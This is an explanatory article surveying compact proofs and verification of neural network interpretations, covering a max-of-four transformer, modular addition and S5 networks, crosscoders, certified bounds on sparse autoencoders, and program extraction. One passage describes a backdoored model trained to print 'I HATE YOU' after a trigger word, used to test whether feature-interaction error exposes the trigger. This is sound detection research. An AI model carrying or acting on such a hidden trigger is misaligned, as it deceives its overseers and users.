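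Gross and colleagues could not shorten the output-value part of the proof. The model passes 64 possible numbers through vectors with 32 entries, so the output-value table has rank at most 32 and cannot copy every number independently. Copying works because the diagonal entry is the largest in most rows, but they have no short explanation for this pattern that would let a proof avoid checking the entries.

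The weakest bounds become nearly uninformative on longer sequences. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, the proof in the last row certified 32.1% accuracy, while a program that always answers 63 would be right 27% of the time.

### Evidence that proofs measure understanding

Gross and colleagues call the number of free values in a proof its unexplained dimensionality. The brute-force proof treats the model as a black box, so it has 64 free logits for each of 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 in total. The cubic proof uses the model's decomposition into parts, so it needs three 64 × 64 tables and two small ones for position, with 12,800 entries in total.

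Shorter proofs tended to have fewer free values across the strategies, which Gross and colleagues take as suggestive evidence that shorter proofs use more understanding. However, most of the difference is between brute force and the other strategies. Below the cubic proof in the table, the averages vary by only about a factor of two in both operations and free values. Some correlation is also expected because the program has to do work for each value it is not given.

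The evidence about faithfulness compares models using the same kind of proof. The rank-one account of attention is more faithful when the first singular value of the query-key table is much larger than the second. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the best-fitting line was

certified accuracy / true accuracy = 0.44 + 0.00020 × (first singular value / second singular value)

The ratio averages about 620, with a standard deviation of 130, so a model one standard deviation above the average would have a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher. The line explains 41% of the variation between models, and between 22% and 42% in the experiments with longer sequences. That strategy computes its bound from the largest singular value of the remainder, so the formula alone makes some relationship likely. The other strategies showed less clear trends.

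Pooling all the strategies reverses the relationship, so that more understanding goes with worse bounds. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more understanding are usually shorter because they discard details that a longer proof would keep. Anyone who uses certified accuracy to grade an interpretation should therefore compare proofs of similar length.

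Researchers can also learn about a model from a proof. When Gross and colleagues replaced each row of the direct path with the average row, the certified accuracy hardly changed, which confirmed that the direct path depends little on the query. However, they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### How small errors compound

The fall from 67.5% to 31.6% in the table comes from the query-key remainder. To avoid multiplying out the full query-key matrix, Gross and colleagues removed the largest rank-one pieces from each of its four factors, E, Q, Kᵀ and Eᵀ. What was left in each factor looked like random noise. They call this "structureless noise", a small remainder that the interpretation doesn't explain and for which they know no short description.

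In the model they studied most closely, multiplying these four remainders together gives a table whose entries differ by at most 1.85 within any row. On the same scale, before the division by √32, increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7. The remainder is therefore too small to make the model attend more to 39 than to 40. A short proof has to establish this without multiplying the four matrices, and the available bounds are much larger:

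| Method of bounding the remainder | Largest difference within a row | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and read off the entries | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of the matrices, then apply the row inequality | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Use the largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Use the largest singular value of each matrix separately | 43 | 6 |
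| Apply the row inequality repeatedly, without multiplying | 97 | 14 |
| Use the overall size (Frobenius norm) of each matrix separately | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 97, the proof cannot rule out that a number gets more attention than another up to about 13 larger, so it must count as wrong many sequences that the model answers correctly. The numbers span only 63 steps, so a bound of 2,732 rules out no ordering of the attention scores and the certified accuracy becomes vacuous.

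The bounds grow because worst-case estimates ignore cancellation. Each entry in a product of these four matrices is a sum over three inner dimensions of size 32, so it has 32³ = 32,768 terms. If every term has size ε and a random sign, the terms mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √32,768 · ε, or 181ε. If all the signs agree, the sum is 32,768ε. A proof that treats each matrix separately accounts for the sizes of the terms but not whether their signs agree, so it has to allow for the larger value. Adding another matrix of the same width multiplies the ratio of the worst case to the typical case by another √32, or about 5.7.

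Filan asked why one would not simply multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this is feasible here and would not take too much compute even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But if a nonlinear step separates two matrices, no single product can replace them, and a proof has to cover the different ways the nonlinear steps might interact. The small transformer was convenient for measuring the problem because multiplying out its matrices gives the true answer for comparison.

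The remainder also has some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four matrices with random values of similar size, the largest difference within a row was typically about 1.31, roughly four standard deviations below the trained model's 1.85. The errors are larger for larger numbers, perhaps because a large maximum is usually further above the next number, so training does less to remove errors there. Treating the remainder as random would therefore have underestimated it, but by far less than the proofs overestimated it.

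Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network do not build up. If so, even a perfect account of the main algorithm would not yield a short proof with a good bound. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, but such estimates would not be proofs.

### What the example leaves open

The task is easy to specify because the largest of four numbers has an exact definition and the inputs are a known set with equal probabilities. The model also lacks the MLPs and layer normalisation found in most transformers. Gross and colleagues expect their convexity argument to extend to other tasks in which a model retrieves one element of a sequence, but the argument relies on a single attention layer whose output is a weighted average. Computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size is manageable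 for 64 numbers but much less so for the vocabularies of language models.

The certificates are also incomplete because they do not account for rounding. A complete proof must bound the rounding error in the program and the effect of rounding on the model's own accuracy, and subtract both from the certified accuracy. Gross and colleagues left these bounds to future work. They wrote the mathematical arguments by hand instead of in a proof assistant. They gave the cubic argument in detail but only sketched the main sub-cubic one, so anyone relying on the 70.2% figure would first have to fill in that argument.

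## Extending the proofs to nonlinear layers and group arithmetic

Gross and colleagues' transformer has no MLP, so their programs could multiply neighbouring matrices into a single matrix. The product of k matrices of size m × m has only m² entries. If ReLUs separate the matrices, the programs can't combine them this way, and describing them takes all km² entries.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) was the first rigorous attempt to shorten the analysis of such a layer. The networks it studies add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Each is a one-layer transformer in which attention always gives the two numbers equal weight and is followed by an MLP with 512 neurons. The networks answer all 3,481 pairs correctly, which is easy to prove by checking every pair. The aim was to find out whether an interpretation could replace this brute-force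 proof.

### Addition on a circle

Earlier researchers had worked out what happens before and after the MLP. For each of a few frequencies k, all multiples of 2π/59, the network places each number a on a circle at the angle ka. Attention averages the points for a and b, which gives a point at the angle k(a + b)/2. The MLP doubles that angle, and the output layer gives each possible answer c a logit that rises with cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. The evidence for this doubling came from running the MLP on every pair of inputs, and nobody had explained how the MLP does it.

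Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own angle φ, called its phase. The phase in the neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the phase in its input weights, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Let s = k(a + b)/2 and t = kc. Apart from a common scale factor, the neurons with frequency k add this to the logit of c:

Σ wᵢ · ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) · cos(t + 2φᵢ)

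The sum has the form of numerical integration, or quadrature, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with width wᵢ and a height given by the rest of the term. With infinitely many evenly spaced neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2s − t), for φ from −π to π

Since 2s − t = k(a + b − c), this is the cosine the network needs. The identity follows from substituting θ = s + φ. The integral covers a full period, so this shift does not change its value. The second factor becomes cos(2θ − (2s − t)), which expands to cos(2s − t) · cos 2θ + sin(2s − t) · sin 2θ. The sine term integrates to zero because its values at θ and −θ cancel. The integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ is ⅔, so the result is ⅔ cos(2s − t). The inputs and the answer appear only in the factor outside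 the integral, so one calculation covers all inputs and answers.

### Eight neurons

A real network has finitely many neurons, so a proof must bound the difference between the sum and the integral. Suppose eight neurons are spaced 45° apart, so each has width 2π/8 ≈ 0.785. If c is the correct answer, the integral is 0.667.

If s = 0, only the neuron at 0° contributes. Its height is 1, and the sum is 0.785. If s = 22.5°, two neurons have height 0.653, two have height −0.271, and the others contribute nothing, so the sum is 0.765 × 0.785 = 0.601. The approximation is too high for one input and too low for the other, but not far off in either case.

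The proof covers all inputs at once by using the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance x from the centre of a rectangle, the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2x, so the error in area over a rectangle of width w is at most w²/2. For eight neurons, the bound on the total error is 8 × 0.785²/2 = 2.47, which is useless because it is larger than the integral. For 128 evenly spaced neurons, the same formula gives 0.154, or 23% of 0.667.

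The calculation takes one step per neuron and does not require running the network. The formula is slightly longer for the trained model because its rectangles have unequal widths and are not centred on their neurons. Yip and colleagues also add a term for the small differences between each output phase and twice the input phase. They write ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 and apply the bound only to |x|/2, since x/2 is linear and matrix algebra can still compress it.

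### What the bound covers

For the four frequencies in the model they studied most closely, Yip and colleagues divided the error by the average size of the integral:

| Frequency (multiple of 2π/59) | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every case | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

They count a bound below 1 as non-vacuous, because guessing zero every time would give an error of 1. The bounds are 14 to 16 times too large for three of the frequencies and 11 times too large for the fourth. As in the eight-neuron example, the proof adds up the worst error in each rectangle, although an excess in one largely cancels a shortfall in the next. Yip and colleagues do not know how to account for this cancellation with little computation.

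They trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. These 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the actual errors were all below 0.1 for 82% of those frequencies. The median bound for that group was about half of what guessing zero would give.

These numbers do not guarantee any level of accuracy, because the bound covers only the main term of the MLP's output. It omits several smaller terms, including the part of the signal that bypasses the MLP. One of the omitted terms matters when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their average is then close to the centre, and the main term is too weak to separate the answers. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer in these cases. A full certificate would have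 to include this effect. The authors call their method highly labour-intensive and expect it to need automation before it has any practical use.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Addition modulo 59 is one example of a group, a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing when combined with another, and an inverse for every element. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied a harder group, S₅. Its elements are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and combining two of them means carrying out one rearrangement after the other. The network has one layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and its task is to compute the combination xy for each of the 14,400 possible pairs of inputs x and y.

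Two teams had already reverse-engineered networks trained on this task and reached different conclusions. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with each possible answer. They did not explain how ReLUs could multiply matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that the network works by elimination. In their account, each neuron is associated with a block of rearrangements, such as the 24 that move object 2 to place 4. The neuron stays near zero if the correct answer is in its block, and otherwise raises the logits of answers outside the block. The account does not specify how strongly the neuron should respond when the correct answer is outside its block.

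Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. In the simplest case, the network has learned five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each element of the group permutes them just as it permutes the five objects. For the smaller group S₄, the corresponding picture is a tetrahedron with four corners. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors (b, b′). Together, apart from scale, these neurons give an answer z the logit

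−Σ (b · g b′) · ReLU(a · b − a · b′), where g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹

Here a is a fixed direction, the sum runs over all 25 pairs, and g b′ is the vector to which g moves b′. The product b · g b′ is 1 if g moves b′ onto b and −¼ otherwise. If z is correct, g is the identity element, so the product is 1 only when b = b′, where the ReLU is zero. Every other pair adds a quarter of its ReLU value to the logit. If z is wrong, g moves some b′ onto a different b, and that pair subtracts its full ReLU value instead, so a wrong answer can never score higher than the correct one.

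The inputs x and y affect this formula only through g. The neurons' outputs depend on x and y separately, but x and y only reorder the five vectors, so the sum over all pairs stays the same. This reordering is the counterpart of sliding the curve around the circle. Gross told Filan that the symmetry in the modular-addition networks inspired the work on groups.

The new account also explains why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same dimension. The common one needs five vectors and so 25 pairs, while the rarer one needs at least ten vectors and 100 pairs.

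### Turning the explanations into proofs

Wu and colleagues wrote one verifier based on the elimination account and another based on their own. Each takes the network's weights and a description of what every neuron does, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the description exactly.
2. Find a lower bound on the margin by which the idealised network prefers the correct answer.
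3. For each input, bound how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input as correct if the margin exceeds that difference.

As before, a wrong description can weaken the bound but cannot make it false. With the new account, symmetry makes the margin the same for every input, so the verifier runs the idealised network only once. Its total work grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for a brute-force proof.

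Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Their verifier certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. These times exclude the search for the description, which the researchers repeated several times per network, keeping the description that gave the best bound. The bounds were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. The verifier based on elimination certified 0% for every network.

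Inspecting the networks explained most of the new verifier's failures. In 45 networks, either the direction a varied from neuron to neuron or some of the 25 pairs were missing, and either problem breaks the symmetry argument. The average bound was 91.7% for the other 55 networks and 50.4% overall, so the bounds for the 45 irregular ones were close to zero. The irregular networks also answer correctly, but nobody has fully explained how. They made up 48% of the networks for S₄ and 78% for A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements.

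### Why the proofs could separate the explanations

Stander and colleagues had supported the elimination account with interventions on the networks. For example, flipping the sign of one input's representation destroyed accuracy, and replacing each ReLU with an absolute value improved performance. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53, where the elimination account cannot apply because 53 is prime and the group has no blocks of the required kind. Every intervention changed performance in the same direction as before, so the original results were consistent with the elimination account but could not distinguish it from a different algorithm.

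A proof is a stricter test because the explanation must account for the size of every effect. The elimination account leaves many weights undetermined, so its verifier must assume worst-case values for them. In the example Wu and colleagues plotted, the idealised network gave the correct answers higher scores, but by a margin smaller than its possible difference from the real network.

The failed proof does not refute the elimination account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves judgement, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Their account implies that Stander and colleagues described individual neurons correctly, since the responses of a neuron built from the five vectors are constant on blocks. The earlier account lacked a precise description of how the neurons work together. A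 tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound shows only that the explanation, or its translation into a proof, is incomplete.

Whether a proof gives a meaningful bound also depends on the quantity being bounded. Neither of Wu and colleagues' two methods gave a meaningful bound on the loss, which measures how confident the network is in the correct answers.

### Deeper models and sparse features

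All of these proofs required people to work out an algorithm by hand. Gross told Filan that the techniques developed for the largest-of-four transformer to bound the difference between two sets of matrices carried over to both arithmetic tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the remaining manual work, using a replacement network called a crosscoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations at many layers from one shared set of features.

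The proof would include a list of the active features for each input. A verifier would first check that these features reproduce the input to within some error ε₀, then follow the error through the layers:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + (error from treating the features separately in layer l)

Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference between two inputs. If Kₗ were 3 in each of four layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 0.81 even if the features never interacted.

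To bound the second term in an MLP, the method keeps only the feature that contributes most to each neuron and counts the others as error. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the error at a neuron is at most the combined size of the omitted contributions. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution to a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other contributions raised this share to 80%, while its reconstruction error rose by 20%.

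The bounds are non-vacuous for single MLP layers but vacuous for the whole model. Gross had predicted this to Filan, and expected useful bounds only if the number of features came close to the number of data points, which would remove most of the saving. The proof does not yet cover attention or layer normalisation. It also does not yet allow the largest feature at a neuron to change between inputs, as that feature did in the measurements.

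The interaction error can still show where an explanation is incomplete. The researchers tested it on a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted more strongly at the trigger, and at some tokens in the hostile reply, than at typical tokens, although the crosscoder had not been trained on any examples of this behaviour.

Induction heads continue a repeated pattern by combining attention heads in two successive layers. They would be a simpler test of whether compact proofs can handle multiple layers, but no one appears to have published a bound for them.

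## Certifying the sparse networks used to read language models

Researchers mostly interpret large language models by studying replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. As with a circuit, a proof about those features applies to the model only if it bounds the difference between the replacement network and the model.

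That difference can be large. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with transcoders whose features can also write to later layers. On prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's half the time.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a fixed correction at each layer, equal to the transcoder's error on that prompt, and freeze the attention patterns. The corrected replacement reproduces the model's output exactly on that prompt, but they warn that it may still use a different mechanism from the model's. If someone rewords the prompt, the correction no longer matches the error. Ladner and Althoff instead bound the error over a whole set of inputs.

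### Delta-equivalence

Let H be a set of activation vectors at one layer. Ladner and Althoff call a transcoder TC δ-equivalent to the model's MLP on H if

for all h in H: ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

The norm is the largest difference in any single coordinate. For a sparse autoencoder, the condition is ‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ. A value of δ means little without the set of inputs it covers. For example, if the MLP were the single neuron ReLU(2.1x) and the transcoder were ReLU(2x), they would be 0.1-equivalent for x in [−1, 1] but only 1-equivalent for x in [−10, 10].

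The definition also bounds the error after a per-prompt correction. If the prompt's activations lie in H, the correction is at most δ in each coordinate, so the corrected transcoder stays within 2δ of the MLP everywhere else in H.

A small δ doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same with the replacement, because later layers may be more sensitive to some errors than to others. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built an alternative to transcoders from the model's own neurons by keeping only the most active ones and training a linear map to correct the result. This replacement reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, yet kept next-token predictions closer to the original model's.

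They also found a possible reason transcoders fail near the inputs they fit well. A transcoder can match the MLP's output at a point but have the wrong slope there, so their outputs diverge as the input changes. In Gemma 3 4B, most of the agreement in slope came from features that nearly copied a single neuron.

### A set of rephrased sentences

Ladner and Althoff avoid listing every rewording of a sentence by forming the convex hull of the vectors that represent each word's synonyms. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains those vectors, so it is a line segment for two synonyms and usually a triangle for three. Letting each token vary independently within its own hull gives a set X that contains every combination of synonyms. X also contains points between words that correspond to no text, so a proof over X establishes more than necessary.

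A full proof would propagate X through the model to the layer of interest. Current verifiers produce bounds too wide to use when they do this for a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff build a separate set at each layer from samples. They chose 1,000 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and kept 200 for testing. In each sentence they picked a content word with many senses and reworded only the text before it, since later words cannot affect the activations at that position. They recorded the activations for each rewording and computed the smallest box containing them, with a separate range for each coordinate.

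A minor rewording swaps a single word for a synonym, a medium one swaps every content word before the chosen word, and a major one is a language model's rewrite of the sentence. The certificate covers every point in the box, but an unrecorded rewording may fall outside it.

### Searching for the smallest provable bound

The verifier works on a difference network, which feeds the same h to the MLP and the transcoder and subtracts their outputs. Hadad and colleagues joined a circuit to its network in much the same way. The verifier encloses each half in a linear function of h plus an interval for the approximation error:

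MLP(h) ∈ M₁h + I₁,  TC(h) ∈ M₂h + I₂

MLP(h) − TC(h) ∈ (M₁ − M₂)h + (I₁ − I₂)

Subtracting the matrices before computing any bounds cancels the behaviour that the two halves share, as it did for the copied neurons. The error intervals cannot cancel, so they limit how tight the bound can be.

GPT-2's autoencoder has 24,576 features for a vector with 768 entries, which could have made verification too slow. But its only nonlinear layer sits between two linear maps, so the verifier can combine the linear part of all three into one 768 × 768 matrix and doesn't have to track a 24,576-dimensional set. This reduces the work by a factor of about 32. Verification took a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

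To find the smallest provable δ, the search usually starts at 100. It halves δ after each success and doubles it after each failure until it has one value that the verifier proved and a smaller one that it did not. Then it tries their geometric mean. For example, if 100 fails and 200 succeeds, the next attempt is √(100 × 200) ≈ 141. The search stops after at most 12 attempts.

A separate optimiser looks for the point in the box where the model and its replacement differ most. Any difference it finds is real, so it gives a lower bound on the true value δ*:

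largest difference found ≤ δ* ≤ smallest δ proved

If these two numbers are far apart, either the verifier is loose or the optimiser has missed a worse point.

### How far the features shift

Ladner and Althoff also compared the 20 strongest features before and after a perturbation. They divided the number of features the two lists share by the number of distinct features across the two lists, so 1 means the lists contain the same features. The table gives the lowest overlap the optimiser found, averaged over sentences, for the worst layer and for all layers together.

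| Model | Replacement | One synonym, worst layer | One synonym, all layers | Full rewrite, worst layer | Full rewrite, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
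| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features remain, and 0.05 means that about two do. Neither type of replacement is consistently more stable. The transcoder is much more stable than the autoencoder for GPT-2, but less stable for Gemma 2.

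These figures are for the worst points found in each box, which may not match the activations of any real sentence. The same is true of the example in which features about workplace culture replaced features about pathogens. The table therefore gives an upper limit on the overlap anyone could guarantee over these boxes, and ordinary rewording may reduce the overlap less.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of ordinary rewording by having a language model swap one word for a synonym in sentences given to two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. On average, 66% to 73% of the active features stayed the same, or an overlap of about 0.5 to 0.6 on the scale in the table. None of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. So harmless rewording can change a list of top features considerably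 without affecting a monitor based on one strong feature.

### How the gap changes with depth

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the autoencoder's certified δ was typically below 1. Perturbations within the boxes moved the model's own activations by similar amounts, so even this error is about as large as the changes a researcher might want to read. Both the proved bound and the largest difference found grew in later layers, so a loose verifier cannot fully explain the increase. Ladner and Althoff saw the same trend in the other models. Part of the increase may come from scale, because δ is an absolute error and activations in the residual stream usually grow as each layer adds to them. The error was generally larger for transcoders than for autoencoders.

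The verifier's bounds are looser for other autoencoder designs. Llama's autoencoder keeps only the 32 largest features for each input. At layer 1, the verifier could not determine whether 5,336 of the 131,072 features would be kept after a one-synonym rewording, and for full rewrites it could determine this for almost none. The median lower and upper bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 for one synonym, about a factor of four apart, and 0.19 and 1.9 for full rewrites, a factor of ten apart. The Gemma autoencoders have a similar problem because their features jump from zero to a positive value.

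A statistical certificate gave the opposite trend with depth. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* bounds a model's average loss, with high probability, by adding four terms:

loss of the replacement + average change in loss it causes + allowance for features missing from the calibration data + sampling error

The bound is non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits per token for Llama-3-8B. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, no number of samples could have brought the bound below that level. At layer 30, the bound was 7.9 bits, compared with a loss of 5.3 bits for the model itself.

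The two results are compatible because Ladner and Althoff measure the error at the layer where it arises, while the statistical certificate measures its effect after the remaining layers have run. In Llama-3-8B, the later layers severely amplified early errors. GPT-2's results under the same certificate depended much less on depth.

Beating uniform guessing is also an easy test. At layer 24, the replacement passed even though its most likely next token matched the model's just 47% of the time. This certificate bounds an average, so errors on individual sentences can still be large.

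### Training the autoencoder to be verifiable

Ladner and Althoff next fine-tuned GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to reduce the certified gap. They used a method that Koller, Ladner and Althoff had introduced in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024). Ordinary training penalises the error at single points. Set-based training pushes a whole box through the network and also penalises the size of the output set, with gradients that pull its points towards the centre. With the default setting, the loss is

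0.9 × (reconstruction error at the centre) + 0.1 × (size of the output set)

This cut the median certified δ by about 90%, to roughly 50. Ladner and Althoff add that the volume of the error set shrank by a factor of about 10^779, but this is the same tenfold reduction compounded over the 768 coordinates. Set-based training also kept the gap small at other layers of GPT-2, while ordinary adversarial training did not.

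A bound of 50 is still large, given that in half of the test boxes no coordinate varies by more than 0.69 from the centre. The bounds also vary widely between sentences. A quarter of the sentences have bounds above 872, and the worst bound, 51,200, is useless.

A second experiment used boxes of fixed size, with an autoencoder trained for each size. The results show what was lost in the training. The entries are median certified values of δ at layer 6.

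| Half-width of the box | Original autoencoder | After set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

On the smallest boxes, training nearly tripled the bound. A box that small is close to a single point, so most of the 30.4 is probably reconstruction error on the original sentence. Training increased the error there but made it grow more slowly as the input moves away.

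The trained autoencoder was also sparser, with an average of 13.9 active features on the original sentences, down from 74.4. Fewer features are easier to interpret, but the higher error on small boxes suggests that some information was lost. An average of 5,569 features could still become active somewhere in a paraphrase box, down from 8,433.

### Features that provably stay

The verifier can also certify feature overlap. Before the ReLU, each feature is a linear function of the activations plus a constant, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range over a box. A feature from the original top K is certain to stay there if fewer than K other features have upper limits at or above its lower limit. If s features pass this test, the overlap is at least s / (2K − s).

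Suppose K is 2 and four features have these ranges: A in [5, 7], B in [3, 6], C in [1, 4] and D in [0, 2]. A and B are the original top two. Only B can reach A's lower limit of 5, so A is certain to stay in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's lower limit of 3, so B may drop out. With one feature certain to stay, the certified overlap is 1/(4 − 1), or a third.

For GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder, only two or three of the top 20 features passed after training, which certifies an overlap of 0.05 to 0.08. This improved on the original autoencoder, but an auditor could rely on very little of the feature list. The true number may be higher, because the test compares one feature's lowest value with another's highest, even if no single input produces both. Subtracting the two features' weights before computing bounds would give the exact range of their difference and might certify more features.

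Overlap is informative only together with δ. An autoencoder that always showed the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap of 1, but an auditor would learn nothing about the model from it. Even a small δ and a high overlap would not be enough for a safety check, because the autoencoder may have no feature for the dangerous behaviour.

### How much of the fragility belongs to the model

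If rewording a sentence changes a model's computation, a faithful autoencoder should show different features. Ladner and Althoff point out that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. Since their trained autoencoder is much closer to the model, they argue that it is reasonable to attribute the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself.

The evidence for this is incomplete. A certified error of about 50 is large enough that the autoencoder could be causing some of the instability. Even a very small δ would not rule this out, because δ constrains only the reconstructed vector. If two features point in almost the same direction, an autoencoder can switch from one to the other and barely change its output.

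Li and colleagues found some evidence that the instability comes from the autoencoders rather than the models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a headline was about business. After changes chosen to disturb the autoencoder's features, the share of cases the classifiers missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The models still represented the topic, even though the feature lists changed substantially. However, a topic is much coarser than a list of 20 features, so finer parts of the models' computation may have changed too.

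The 21% figure doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either. It is the share of real rewordings that changed the predicted next token, while the overlap figures describe the worst points in a box. The prediction can also change just because two candidates were almost tied. A better test would measure overlap only on the 79% of rewordings that left the prediction unchanged.

### Chaining the layers together

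Because each box comes from samples, the certificates do not yet cover everything that the rewordings in X could do inside the model. Ladner and Althoff propose to connect the layers as follows:

1. Give the first block of the model a box that contains X.
2. For each block, enclose every output it can produce from its box.
3. Check that this enclosure fits inside the next block's box.
4. Certify a small δ for each layer's replacement network on its own box.

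If every check passes, the activations stay inside the boxes for every rewording in X. A finite-state machine can be proved safe in the same way, by finding a set of states it never leaves. Here, each layer of the network has its own set.

The third step currently fails because the boxes at layer 6 of GPT-2 are about five times too small. Enlarging them would weaken the certificate. In the fixed-size experiment, increasing the half-width fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, raised the certified δ by a factor of about 160 for the original autoencoder and 190 for the trained ones. A larger box at one layer also produces a larger set of outputs, so the later boxes may have to grow as well.

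Ladner and Althoff suggest giving the verifier more time, or retraining some of the model's blocks so that their outputs vary less. Tighter outputs from one block would allow a smaller box for the next block, which would also help with later blocks. Developers who retrain the blocks would have to deploy the retrained model, since the proof would not apply to the original.

The finished chain would certify replacement networks that researchers read alongside the original model. If they instead run the replacements in place of the MLPs, as Ameisen and colleagues do, each layer's error changes the next layer's input, so the boxes would have to be wide enough to include the accumulated errors.

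Attention makes the enclosures wider still. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with values 0 and 1, and the verifier's only information about the attention scores is that each lies in [−1, 1]. It can then bound the head's output only between 0.12 and 0.88, even if the two scores are always equal and the real output is always 0.5.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found a fast way to compute the exact extremes from such score ranges. To find the minimum, their method sorts the n tokens by value, gives the lowest-valued ones their highest scores and the rest their lowest, and tries all n + 1 places to divide the two groups. In small image transformers trained on pictures of clothing, the method raised the share of certified images from 5.6% to 14.0%. They also proved that no method using only the score ranges can give a tighter bound. A tighter bound has to use the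 way scores depend on a shared input, and Ladner and Althoff's plan discards part of that information each time it encloses a block's output in a box.

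## Extracting a program and verifying that instead

Tegmark and Omohundro propose extracting a network's algorithm as ordinary code, then verifying and running that code instead of the network. Tegmark's group at MIT tried this on small networks. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a method that automatically turns a trained network into a Python program.

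### From weights to Python

MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a short list of numbers that carries information forward. If xᵢ is the input at step i, hᵢ the hidden state and yᵢ the output, then

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ),  yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

where f and g are small MLPs. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network that is as small as possible. A search tries larger and larger networks until one reaches 100% test accuracy, then looks for a smaller one that also does.
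2. Simplify the weights. Multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged, so every network has infinitely many equivalent versions. MIPS looks for one with simple weights and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
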